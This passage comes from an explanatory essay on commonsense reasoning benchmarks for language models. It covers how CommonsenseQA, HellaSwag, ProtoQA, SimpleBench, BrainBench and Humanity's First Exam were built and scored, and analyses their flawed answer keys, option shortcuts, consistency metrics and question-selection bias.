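3. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw these four words and wrote three questions about a river, one for each place, so that the other two places would be wrong answers.
4. The worker added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own.
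5. Two other workers tried to answer the question. The researchers kept it if at least one of them succeeded.

One question is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. To choose the waterfall, a person has to know that an upright cup catches only water that comes from above. The sunny day matters because rain would also fill the cup on the bridge or the mountain.

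In another question, someone wants to stand where they can see water falling without getting wet. The answer is "bridge", and "waterfall" is now wrong, although it is the option most closely associated with falling water. A program that relies on word association would answer the cup question correctly but get this one wrong.

The remaining question asks where someone is if they are crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, bank and island, and the official answer is valley. One can reach this answer by elimination, since a waterfall would soak the whole body and a bridge would keep the feet dry. But hardly anyone wading across a river would say they were in a valley, and someone who has just stepped into the shallows could fairly say they were at the bank. The worker had to write a question with the answer "valley" because ConceptNet had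 supplied the word.

Many questions like this would pass the check in step 5. If a question has no clear answer and both checkers guess among the five options, at least one of them will be right 36 per cent of the time.

Talmor and colleagues kept 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers wrote, at a cost of 33 cents each. Ten of the 122 workers wrote more than 85 per cent of the questions, so the set largely reflects what ten people thought everyone knows. TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA*, the web page for downloading the set, lists its size as 12,102. The researchers also bar systems that use ConceptNet from the leaderboard, presumably because four of the five options come from ConceptNet, so a system that looked up a question's concept there, such as "river", could rule out the option the worker had made up.

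### What made the questions hard

Talmor and colleagues trained several systems on 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on another 10 per cent. The largest version of BERT did best, with 55.9 per cent correct, and OpenAI's first GPT model got 45.5 per cent. Guessing would get 20 per cent. The human baseline was 88.9 per cent on 100 questions, but the researchers took the majority answer of five workers for each question, so a single worker would probably score lower.

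Most of the difficulty came from the tempting wrong answers. When the researchers replaced them with random concepts, BERT's score rose to 92.3 per cent. Web searches didn't help much, as one would expect from reporting bias. A reading-comprehension system given 100 search results for every question and option scored 32.0 per cent.

The researchers also went through 100 questions to see where BERT went wrong. It answered 77.7 per cent correctly when a word in the question hinted at the answer. It did worst, at 23.8 per cent, when the answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong option met one of them. For example, one wrong option was the Library of Congress, where people can store a book, but not while they are travelling.

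BERT also scored only 35.4 per cent on questions where two options were true but only the more specific one counted as correct. These made up 31 per cent of the sample. One asks where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop. The official answer is Iowa, and "town" is marked wrong, though it is a reasonable answer.

Recent models do better, though by less than one might expect. Balepur and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of CommonsenseQA and found an average score of about 77 per cent. Two small Gemini models did unusually badly across the researchers' tests, which must have lowered the average. There appears to be no published score for the leading models of late 2026.

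Flawed questions probably account for part of the remaining gap. On the CommonsenseQA items in which Balepur and colleagues found fewer than two writing errors, the same models averaged 89 per cent, which is the human score. Comparing two strong models on this set today probably measures, in part, which of them agrees more often with the answer key on flawed questions.

### Adults writing for machines

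The questions in CommonsenseQA and the BrainPlay column are about things that nobody teaches. The editors of *Highlights* write BrainPlay to make children think. Adult crowd workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions for a few cents, and the researchers wanted questions that other adults would find easy and programs would find hard.

Because the crowd workers were adults, they asked about adult life. One question is about why someone would pay a television bill, and another is about what an airline might give someone after a very bad flight (a trip in first class). A seven-year-old has no experience of either. Other questions are about school facts, such as the number of hours in a day. Talmor and colleagues classed 13 of the 100 questions they sampled as factual.

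The subjects differ as well. In CommonsenseQA, 47.3 per cent of the questions came from ConceptNet's relation for where things are, though workers never saw the relation and sometimes wrote about something other than location, such as what audiences clap for. The magazine's questions more often involve familiar routines or require a child to imagine how an event would unfold.

The fixed options probably matter more than any of this. For example, the CommonsenseQA question "Where would I not want a fox?" has the options hen house, England, mountains, English hunt and California. In BrainPlay, a child might answer "in my bedroom" or "in the rabbit hutch", and both would be good answers. To answer "the hen house", the child would have to think of hens unprompted, whereas a system taking CommonsenseQA only has to recognise that a fox is unwelcome in a hen house. BERT's jump from 55.9 to 92.3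 per cent shows how much the score depends on the wrong options.

Because each question had one correct answer, the researchers could mark thousands of answers without a judge. But everyday questions often have more than one reasonable answer. In CommonsenseQA, for example, the correct answer to a question about where adults use glue sticks is "office". "Classroom" is marked wrong, even though teachers use glue sticks there.

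### Wrong endings that fool a model

People tend to leave patterns in the wrong options they write, which is probably how BERT could answer so much of MCScript from the options alone. For *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had a language model write the wrong options and used a second model to find the ones that were hardest to detect.

HellaSwag was designed to avoid a flaw in SWAG, which the same team had released the year before. Each SWAG question gives the caption of a moment in a video and four possible next captions. People chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and at first no system reached 60 per cent, but BERT soon got more than 86. Given only the four endings, BERT still chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time, and 60.4 per cent when the words in each ending were also shuffled. A fairly weak language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned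 to recognise its style.

For HellaSwag, the researchers took the openings from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The right ending is whatever came next in the video or article. They chose the wrong endings by a method called adversarial filtering:

1. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT, writes many possible endings for each opening.
2. The researchers split the questions at random into a training part and a test part, and train BERT on the first to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
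3. In the test part, they replace the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with others from GPT's supply.
4. They split the questions again, train a fresh copy of BERT and repeat, until its accuracy stops falling.
5. Online workers look at each opening with six endings, five of them machine-written, and the researchers replace any machine-written ending that the workers find realistic.

In one item, a woman is outside chasing a dog that she wants to bathe. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A person knows that the dog starts out dry and wants to stay dry. In a WikiHow item about driving, one wrong ending is that the driver should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. This is worded like good advice, but any adult can see that it is dangerous.

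One-sentence endings were hardest for BERT, but they also gave people less information. With three sentences, there was more room for signs that GPT had written the ending, and BERT's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. The researchers chose two sentences for WikiHow. Before the workers' check, people got only 60 per cent right on the short video captions, so the researchers kept the 25,000 on which workers agreed most, along with 45,000 WikiHow items.

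On the finished set, people scored 95.6 per cent, again by majority vote of five, and BERT scored 47.3. A BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag, which supports the researchers' view that it had learned SWAG's quirks and little about what happens next. But the filter guarantees only that the questions are hard for a model like BERT, so, as with the ARC Challenge set, later systems would not necessarily fail on the same ones.

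The filtering also changes what counts as a right answer. The woman could just as well have given up on the bath and gone indoors, so HellaSwag works only if the three other endings are implausible, not just different from what happened in one video.

### Choosing an ending without the beginning

The wrong endings in HellaSwag are often too plausible, or else far too implausible. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which most people use for testing because the test answers are private. Claude found at least one other ending as good as the official one in 21.1 per cent of the questions. It disagreed with the official answer in 3.7 per cent and considered every ending implausible in 4.1 per cent. It found the opening ungrammatical in 39.7 per cent, and rated only 4.9 per cent of the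 questions as high quality.

These are one model's judgements, and some of the faults it counted were intentional. Claude found nonsense among the wrong endings in 84.5 per cent of questions, but Zellers and colleagues wanted endings that people would find ridiculous. It also found several good endings in 21.1 per cent of questions, which is a more serious problem because a system can lose marks there for a sensible answer.

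Chizhov and colleagues blame GPT for the bad grammar in HellaSwag's openings. They found it in 95.7 per cent of the openings from videos. But Zellers and colleagues used GPT only to write the wrong endings, so carelessly written captions, or openings that break off mid-sentence, seem likelier causes.

For the input-removal control, the researchers then gave ten language models the endings without the opening, and on average 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the opening with "Lorem ipsum" dummy text had much the same effect. Without the opening, all ten models chose the official ending for 18 per cent of the questions.

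This is a serious problem, though the 68 per cent figure slightly overstates it. The figure includes wrong choices that stayed wrong and questions that a model could answer either way. When it could see all four endings at once, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 got 92 per cent right with the openings and about 70 per cent without them. The openings therefore added about 22 points. The other 45 points above guessing came from the endings alone, where a model can pick the one that reads as if a person wrote it. The length of the endings also helps. A small Llama model from Meta got 72 per cent when the right ending was the longest and 59 per cent when a wrong one was.

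Chizhov and colleagues removed every question that had one of the main faults, that had very uneven endings, or that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the opening. They released the remaining 1,525 questions, about 15 per cent of the original set, as GoldenSwag. Larger models scored higher on this set than before and smaller ones lower, which suggests that it separates them better. The smaller models also did worse than guessing when they didn't see the openings, partly because the researchers had used the same models to choose which questions to remove.

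### Rules from the people who write exams

Balepur and colleagues checked whether GoldenSwag was really cleaner as part of an audit of 12 question sets. They used BenchMarker, a toolkit that has language models look for three kinds of fault. It searches the web for each question to see whether a model might have memorised it, and looks for shortcuts in the answer options. It also checks each question against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice tests, such as having one right answer and believable wrong ones.

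The shortcut check is more careful than the usual input-removal control. Suppose a model sees only four options, a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, and chooses the soda can. It may have picked the odd one out, since the can is the only drink. Or it may have used real knowledge to work out that the others are hard to recycle, so the question must be about recycling. Balepur and colleagues therefore had the models guess the missing question too, and counted a shortcut only if the model chose the right option but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models answered 83 per cent of questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6 per cent of the questions had a shortcut by this definition.

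That should lead us to judge some everyday sets less harshly, but not HellaSwag, where the researchers found shortcuts in 31 per cent of the sample. Every HellaSwag item also broke at least two writing rules. Some of these violations come from the format, because the rules require a direct question and HellaSwag instead asks for the end of a passage.

Questions from school exams, such as those in ARC, broke far fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or programs, but they turned up on the web more often because flashcard and tutoring sites copy them. In seven of the 12 sets, the researchers suspect that more than 90 per cent of the items break two or more rules. Dropping those items moved some of the ten models up or down the ranking by as many as two places. Dropping the items with shortcuts, or those found online, changed no model's rank.

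The audit's weak point is its judges. The best single model agreed with the researchers' labels for writing errors on 82 per cent of the items from AI benchmarks, compared with 74 per cent for a judge that never reported an error. The broad difference between exams and crowd-written sets is probably real, but the shares themselves are approximate.

GoldenSwag improves on the original but makes some problems worse. The share of items with several right answers fell from 18 to 4 per cent, and the ten models' average score rose from 78 to 84. But the share of items whose endings don't fit the opening grammatically rose from 68 to 79 per cent, and there were slightly more shortcuts.

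Davis was already pessimistic about the field before either audit. His 2023 survey, *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, covers more than a hundred text-based benchmarks, and Chizhov and colleagues cite it for the finding that poor questions are widespread. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the faults Davis points out include incorrect questions, unnatural language and questions that need expert knowledge rather than common sense.

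The gaps in these benchmarks matter as much as their faults, and Davis's list of hard subjects for SQUABU is a useful checklist for finding them. CommonsenseQA was built from links between pairs of concepts, so it has many questions about where things are and hardly any room for questions about someone shaking a jar of peanuts or a line of canaries going back to 1750. HellaSwag covers what happens in the next few seconds or steps. Neither contains anything like Davis's chain of questions about the watermelon and the sandwich bag. Adding more questions written by the same methods would not fill these gaps.

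### How much reasoning an easy question takes

Lian and colleagues looked at a different weakness, which affects even questions with a good answer key. CommonsenseQA, which researchers often treat as a test of knowledge, also requires reasoning, and some questions need much more of it than others. One question asks where all animals live and offers the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Answering it takes a little reasoning, because a person has to check each option for animals that don't live there.

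To measure this, they had Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, reason its way through each question several times. They kept the attempts that ended in the right answer and chose the one that used the fewest facts. The difficulty of a question *Q* is the number of facts in that attempt which the question didn't already contain:

*d*(*Q*) = | *K*(*S*\*) \ *K*(*Q*) |

Here *S*\* is the chosen attempt, *K*(*S*\*) is the set of facts in it, and *K*(*Q*) is the set of facts in the question. The backslash means that the facts in the second set are removed from the first.

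They sorted each set by this number and compared the easiest third with the hardest. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 scored 84.1 per cent on the easiest third of CommonsenseQA and 59.3 per cent on the hardest, a gap of 24.8 points. The gap was 21.1 points on OpenBookQA and 14.2 on the ARC Challenge set. Two benchmarks that contain the same everyday facts could therefore give quite different scores if one needs more steps.

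This result is partly circular, because Llama 3.1 was used both to sort the questions by difficulty and to answer them, and a model probably writes longer explanations for questions it has trouble with. Google's Gemma 2 is a fairer check because it wasn't used in the sorting. Its gap on CommonsenseQA was 19.6 points, so most of the effect seems to be real.

The researchers then gave the models the necessary facts along with the question. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1's score rose from 73.2 to 83.8 per cent, and its gap shrank from 24.8 to 6.9 points. This experiment separates knowledge from reasoning, as Bean and colleagues advise. But the facts came from an attempt that had reached the right answer, so they may sometimes give it away. For example, "The surface of the earth suits every kind of animal" hints at the answer.

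### Asking a hundred people

A benchmark can also accept more than one right answer to a question. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) borrows the format of *Family Feud*, an American television show in which contestants try to guess what 100 people said in a survey. For training, the researchers collected 9,762 of the show's old questions from fan websites. For testing, they wrote 154 new questions, so that no model could have seen them, and asked 100 workers in the United States to answer each one.

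For one question, 100 workers each named something people usually do before they leave the house for work. Showering or cleaning up was mentioned by 43 workers and breakfast by 30. The rest named things such as locking the door, finding the keys, saying goodbye and praying. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into groups by hand, and each group is worth as many points as it has answers.

A system gives a ranked list of answers in its own words, and a program matches each answer to a group by exact wording, synonyms or a language model. Each group counts only once. If a system may give two answers and gives "take a shower" and "eat breakfast", it gets 43 + 30 = 73 points, the most two answers can earn, so its score is 100 per cent. If it answers "take a shower" and "wash", both fall into the same group and it gets 43 of 73 points, or 59 per cent. Another version of the score lets a system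 continue until it has given a set number of wrong answers.

The format has no wrong options to write, so it avoids the problems they caused in CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag. Someone who says "classroom" for the glue sticks would score the share of the crowd that gave the same answer. But answers are scored by popularity rather than truth, so "feed the cat", a perfectly good thing to do before work, scores nothing if none of the 100 workers thought of it. The score also depends on who the workers are. Boratko and colleagues limited the survey to one country, and they set aside training questions that rested on stereotypes, such as one about what little boys love to build models of.

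They also dropped any question for which the eight largest groups held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers. This makes marking more reliable but leaves only questions on which people more or less agree. The best system at the time was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on the old questions, and it scored well below people. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result is no longer much of a guide to how well models do.

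Nguyen and colleagues kept the disagreement in. Their statements have no answer key at all, only the majority opinion of about 23 people each. The score of a person or a model is the geometric mean of how often they side with the majority (consensus) and how often they predict it correctly (awareness):

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Someone who scored 80 per cent on consensus and 70 per cent on predicting other people's answers would get a combined score of about 75 per cent. A model can score on one measure but not the other. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement that 80 per cent of success is showing up, and so lost a point on consensus, but it correctly predicted that most people would agree. This happened for about one statement in ten across the models, usually with proverbs.

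Models scored 71.9 per cent on average, and within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points. Scores were not clearly related to how much people like talking to a model, as measured by votes on a public website (the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance).

In a second experiment, the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary crowd that would agree. For each statement, they then compared the level of agreement within the imaginary crowd to that within the real one. The best model's correlation with people was 0.43. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.60, so even people only partly agree about what is common sense. Unlike people, Gemini Pro 1.0 leaned towards figures of speech.

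Majority scoring suits questions of opinion, such as one about success, better than questions of fact, such as one about a cup under a waterfall, where the majority could be wrong. The problem with CommonsenseQA is that its format treats both kinds of question the same way, so a system loses one mark whether it disagrees about glue sticks or makes a mistake about falling water.

### Stories for daily life, rules for science

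Everyday question sets and science exams may also draw on different parts of what a model has read. *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 28 question sets. For each question, a model wrote either five short stories about a relevant experience or five general rules, then answered with them as context.

For the glue sticks, ChatGPT's rules included that people use them for arts and crafts and that adults often do crafts at home. The office came up only in the fourth rule, alongside the classroom. Its story led directly to the official answer, with Jane using a glue stick to attach charts to a presentation board for a client.

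The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, and for Vicuna, a small open model.

| Set | ChatGPT alone | with stories | with rules | Vicuna alone | with stories | with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, videos | 67.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 42.3 |
| HellaSwag, WikiHow | 73.6 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 28.9 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 35.6 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
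| OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.9 |
| ARC, Easy | 92.5 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| ARC, Challenge | 82.3 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 42.6 | 50.0 | 51.5 |

Vicuna did better with stories on HellaSwag and with rules on the science sets. Bian and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias. Textbooks state scientific facts as rules, but people rarely write down the rules of daily life, which appear in text mostly through what people in stories do. This fits Davis's complaint that exams leave out what any fool knows, and it is another reason to report scores on the two kinds of test separately.

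The pattern is weaker for ChatGPT. On the WikiHow items, it did better with stories than with rules, but worse with either than with no help. On OpenBookQA, a science set, stories worked slightly better. On CommonsenseQA, the choice made no real difference to either model. Another possible explanation for the HellaSwag result is that its items are themselves fragments of narrative, so a story may help because it is the same kind of text.

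Bian and colleagues read 1,390 stories from cases where Vicuna answered correctly without a story but incorrectly with one. Of these stories, 34.0 per cent went off topic and 26.6 per cent described something odd or impossible, often because a wrong answer option had misled the model.

Stories also worked less well than rules for ChatGPT and Vicuna on datasets where a system has to reject false statements. On one of these datasets, 90.2 per cent of Vicuna's mistakes were answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no". Given a false statement, the model tended to write a story in which it was true. People rarely tell stories about, for example, not using a stapler for sewing, so a model has few examples to imitate.

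## Easy questions chosen because leading models miss them

HellaSwag kept the wrong endings that fooled BERT. More recent test writers have applied the same idea to whole questions, choosing ones that people find easy and the best chatbots of the day get wrong. Some target weaknesses that users have already noticed, much as Davis aimed SQUABU at what he expected programs to find hard. Others try every question on several models and discard the ones that no model misses.

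### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test by the team behind AI Explained, a video channel about AI. According to *SimpleBench*, a description by the research group Epoch AI, it has 213 questions with six options each, so guessing gets about 17 per cent. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and trick wording. A made-up example of a trick question could describe a man who puts two scoops of ice cream on a hot pavement every minute for ten minutes, and ask how many whole scoops are there an hour later. The answer is zero, not 20, because the ice cream has melted.

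Every model gets nearly the same instructions, including a statement that it always picks "the most realistic answer". This hint makes a model more likely to take into account that ice cream melts. The team asks each question five times and reports the average.

When the team first wrote its web page, people scored 83.7 per cent and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 41.7. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the models on SimpleBench with 76.4 per cent. In June 2026, Doroshenko listed Anthropic's Claude Fable in first place with 81.9. The team used to state on its page that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable, but has now crossed out that claim. The highest published score appears to be 86.6 per cent, which Tabbit, a website that summarises AI benchmarks, gave for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the best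 score today is probably higher.

It is hard to say when models overtook people, because the human score comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. If their scores typically differed from the average by ten points, the average would be uncertain by nearly eight points either way, a range that includes both 81.9 and 86.6 per cent. The nine also got about one question in six wrong, which is a lot for a test of everyday reasoning, so some of the questions may be harder than they look or have debatable answers.

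### Walking to return a rental car

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories. Each category has five questions built around one trap, such as recommending a broken device for a job it can no longer do. In one question about a rental car, the agency is just across the street and the customer asks whether to walk over or drive.

A customer returning a car has to drive, because the car must end up at the agency and would stay where it is if the customer walked. The rule about carried objects from the bAbI stories covers this case, since the car moves only when someone takes it. The short distance makes no difference, but it misleads models, probably because so much text advises people to walk short distances. Hardly anyone has written that you need to bring the car when you return it. Tang took the idea from a test in which the company Opper AI asked 53 models whether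 to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most recommended walking.

Some other questions have less certain answers. In one, the internet connection is down, and the choice is to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The official answer is to call, because googling needs the internet, but plenty of people would look up the steps on their phone's mobile connection. In another, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the official answer is to sail there, which works only if the boat can still sail. Tang acknowledged the lack of a human baseline as a limitation, so nobody knows how many people would give the "wrong" answer. All eight models got three of the questions wrong on every attempt. Tang considers these blind spots that the models share, but the answer key could also be bad, and asking twenty people would probably show which.

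The models date from 2024 to early 2026. The table gives the percentage of answers each model got right and the percentage of questions it answered correctly every time.

| Model | Answers right | Questions right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0 | 64.0 |
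| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7 | 24.0 |

Tang describes asking every question ten times, but these results can't come from ten runs. Each model's total is out of 300, which is three answers for each of the 100 questions. The category scores include 73 and 87 per cent, which are possible with 15 answers per category (11 and 13 right) but not with 50. With only three runs, getting a question right "every time" is a lenient standard. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten has a 73 per cent chance of answering it correctly in all three runs, but only a 35 per cent chance in all ten.

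The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, gave 241 correct answers over three runs. The 74 questions it always got right account for 222 of those answers, leaving 19 among the other 26 questions. It got each of those 26 right at most twice, so it answered between 10 and 19 of them correctly on some runs and between 7 and 16 wrong on all three. Asking again would sometimes have helped with the first group, but probably not with the second.

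The category that includes the rental car question was one of the two hardest, with an average score of 40 per cent, which Tang calls near chance. The questions Tang prints from this category offer two choices, so guessing would get about half of them right. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none right in 15 attempts, so they must have been following the same misleading cue every time.

Tang also found that extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, raised scores by about three points overall but lowered them in some categories. The largest drop, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics, was a difference of four answers out of 15. That is too few to support Tang's conclusion that extended thinking leads models to abandon correct answers.

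### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test whether a model that can do something easy does it every time. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November 2026.

The researchers started from posts on X and Reddit in which people shared elementary mistakes by new models, and sorted such mistakes into 23 skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill that were easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They also gave each question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one attempt failed.

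For each surviving question, the researchers wrote four variants that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture but left the task the same. The variants also had to make at least one model fail. This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people then tried each original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or search engine, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original.

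The researchers removed another 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy enough, because they had ambiguous wording, wrong answers or unfaithful variants. This suggests that an unchecked set of easy questions could contain many faults. The researchers then cut each of the remaining 136 families to four prompts, for a total of 544, by dropping a variant with a known fault or, if there was none, the redundant variant that models passed most often.

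Only 24 of the 544 prompts are everyday-experience questions. They come from four families on common sense and physical reasoning and two on causes and hypothetical cases. By contrast, 79 families include a picture. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a scene have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. These questions require good eyesight and some patience, but little knowledge of the objects shown.

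Kelly and colleagues don't give each model's score on the six families. The nearest figures are for a group of 18 families on reasoning and language, where three models tied for the best consistency score, 88.9 per cent. A model that always passed 16 families and always failed the other two would get this score. With so few families, the margin of error gives a range of 72 to 100 per cent.

### How the consistency score works

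Kelly and colleagues put each prompt to a model six times and count the correct answers, *c*. The ordinary score is *c*/6. For consistency, they calculate the probability that four of the six answers, picked at random, are all correct:

*R* = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, so C(6, 4) is 15. *R* is 1 with six correct answers, 5/15 (one third) with five, 1/15 with four, and zero with three or fewer.

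A family's score, which Kelly and colleagues call "family pass^4", is the product of *R* for its four prompts. It estimates how often a model would get all four prompts right four times running, or 16 correct answers in a row. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores one third.

Small error rates add up over 16 tries. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 92 per cent chance (0.98⁴) of giving four right answers in a row and about a 72 per cent chance (0.98¹⁶) of giving 16. Someone who gave such a model 16 simple jobs a day would see at least one mistake on more than a quarter of days.

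The next table compares this arithmetic with some of the models' actual scores, in per cent. The "expected" columns are calculated from a model's score on single tries, assuming independent errors.

| Model | One try | Four tries, expected | Four tries, actual | Sixteen tries, expected | Sixteen tries, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 70.1 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 64.5 | 86.9 |
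| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 87.8 | 95.6 | 59.4 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 87.8 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 83.5 | 93.8 | 48.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 91.5 | 33.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 31.3 | 60.9 | 1.0 | 25.6 |

The top five models average 85.8 per cent over 16 tries. Every model in the table scored much higher than it would have if its errors were independent, because errors cluster on particular prompts. A model that always gets one prompt wrong fails one family, while the same number of errors scattered over six prompts could make it fail six.

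### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference between their two measures to unreliability, arguing that nearly every model can solve nearly every family but that models often fail to do so consistently. However, they count a family as solvable if a model gets at least one of the 16 tries right, on any of the four prompts. A model that always answers three prompts correctly and never answers the fourth correctly therefore counts as able to solve the family. Its failure on the fourth prompt then looks like unreliability, even though it gets that prompt wrong on every try.

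The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all four tries right on 97.5 per cent of prompts and at least one right on 97.9 per cent, so its answers varied on very few prompts. Nearly all its errors came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to prompts that a model never got right and half to answers that changed from run to run.

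At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still got at least one of four tries right on 97.9 per cent of prompts. But it got all four right on only 90.7 per cent, and its score over 16 tries fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent. More reasoning removed nearly all of its occasional errors but did not change the number of prompts it never solved.

When one model fails a prompt every time, other models tend to fail it too. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that prompt, and only 11 on the other three combined. The prompt may be harder than the others, or it may have a flaw that the check missed. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the wrong answers, it flagged only 3 per cent as possibly correct. But for a model that fails 11 prompts, two or three bad answer keys would account for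 a good part of the remaining errors.

People have no comparable score. Four people answered each original question in the final set once, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on single tries, though the models' figures also cover the variants. The human figure is too high because, as with OpenBookQA, the researchers had used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. They attribute all the remaining errors to carelessness. If people made independent slips at this rate, they would get 16 in a row right about 21 per cent of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so their true score would be higher, but nobody has measured it by asking a person the same simple question four times.

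### Keeping the questions that models fail

Suppose someone writes 1,000 everyday questions and publishes only the ten that a model gets wrong. The model scores zero on this test, although it answered 99 per cent of the original questions correctly. Starting with 100,000 questions could produce a longer test with the same score. To work out how often the model fails in general, a reader would need to know how many questions the writer discarded. Kelly and colleagues report that 321 questions passed their first selection, but not how many they had tried.

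Their search began with another kind of selection, since people post a chatbot's absurd mistakes but seldom its correct answers. This is reporting bias again, and here it makes failures look more common than they are. BrainBench has the same starting point, because Tang took its categories from failures others had published, along with some from Tang's own testing.

The filter also selects some questions that models nearly always answer correctly. Suppose each of five models gets a question right 98 per cent of the time. If each model tries four times, the probability of at least one mistake in the 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent, so about a third of such questions would pass the filter by chance.

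Kelly and colleagues admit most of this, writing that the test covers elementary tasks chosen to expose blind spots and is not "a uniform sample of everyday queries". They respond that they want to know whether models succeed every time, and that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions. They add that models do about as well on the original questions as on the variants.

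The defence works for comparisons between the newer models, because nobody chose the questions to make GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 look bad. Opus is 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the consistency score over 16 tries. Someone choosing a model to process thousands of simple forms would want to know about the larger gap.

The test can't show how large the problem is. The filter required at least one failure in a handful of tries, so it favoured questions that models get right some of the time, and the consistency score penalises those most heavily. Older models' failures also predict newer models' failures to some extent, since several models tend to fail on the same prompts. The similar scores on originals and variants don't resolve this, because both went through the filter. The test also can't show how much models have improved. GPT-5.5, one of the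 five models used to select the questions, scored 84.5 per cent on single tries. Some of the 13-point gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra must exist because the researchers looked for questions that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries got wrong.

An unbiased estimate of how often models fail everyday questions would need questions drawn at random from what people actually ask. The leading models might all score above 99 per cent on such a test, in which case finding enough errors to study would take thousands of questions. Selecting questions that models fail is a more efficient way to find errors. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week contest for more tasks that leading models still fail, so this kind of selection will continue.

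### Why a model gets an easy question wrong

As with the pin and the carrot, a wrong answer about the rental car can have several causes. The model may lack the information that returning a car involves bringing it, or it may treat the question as the familiar one about whether to walk or drive a short distance. It may also usually answer correctly and have failed this time. Asking the same question ten times would show whether the error is occasional, and asking where the car will be if the customer walks would test whether the model has the information.

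Tang believes that the models know the fact but fail to use it, which is likely for a fact this basic. But Tang didn't ask the models about it directly, so the explanation remains a guess. Models averaged 64.0 per cent on the Chinese version of BrainBench and 66.6 per cent on the English version, so the English wording can't be the main cause of the errors.

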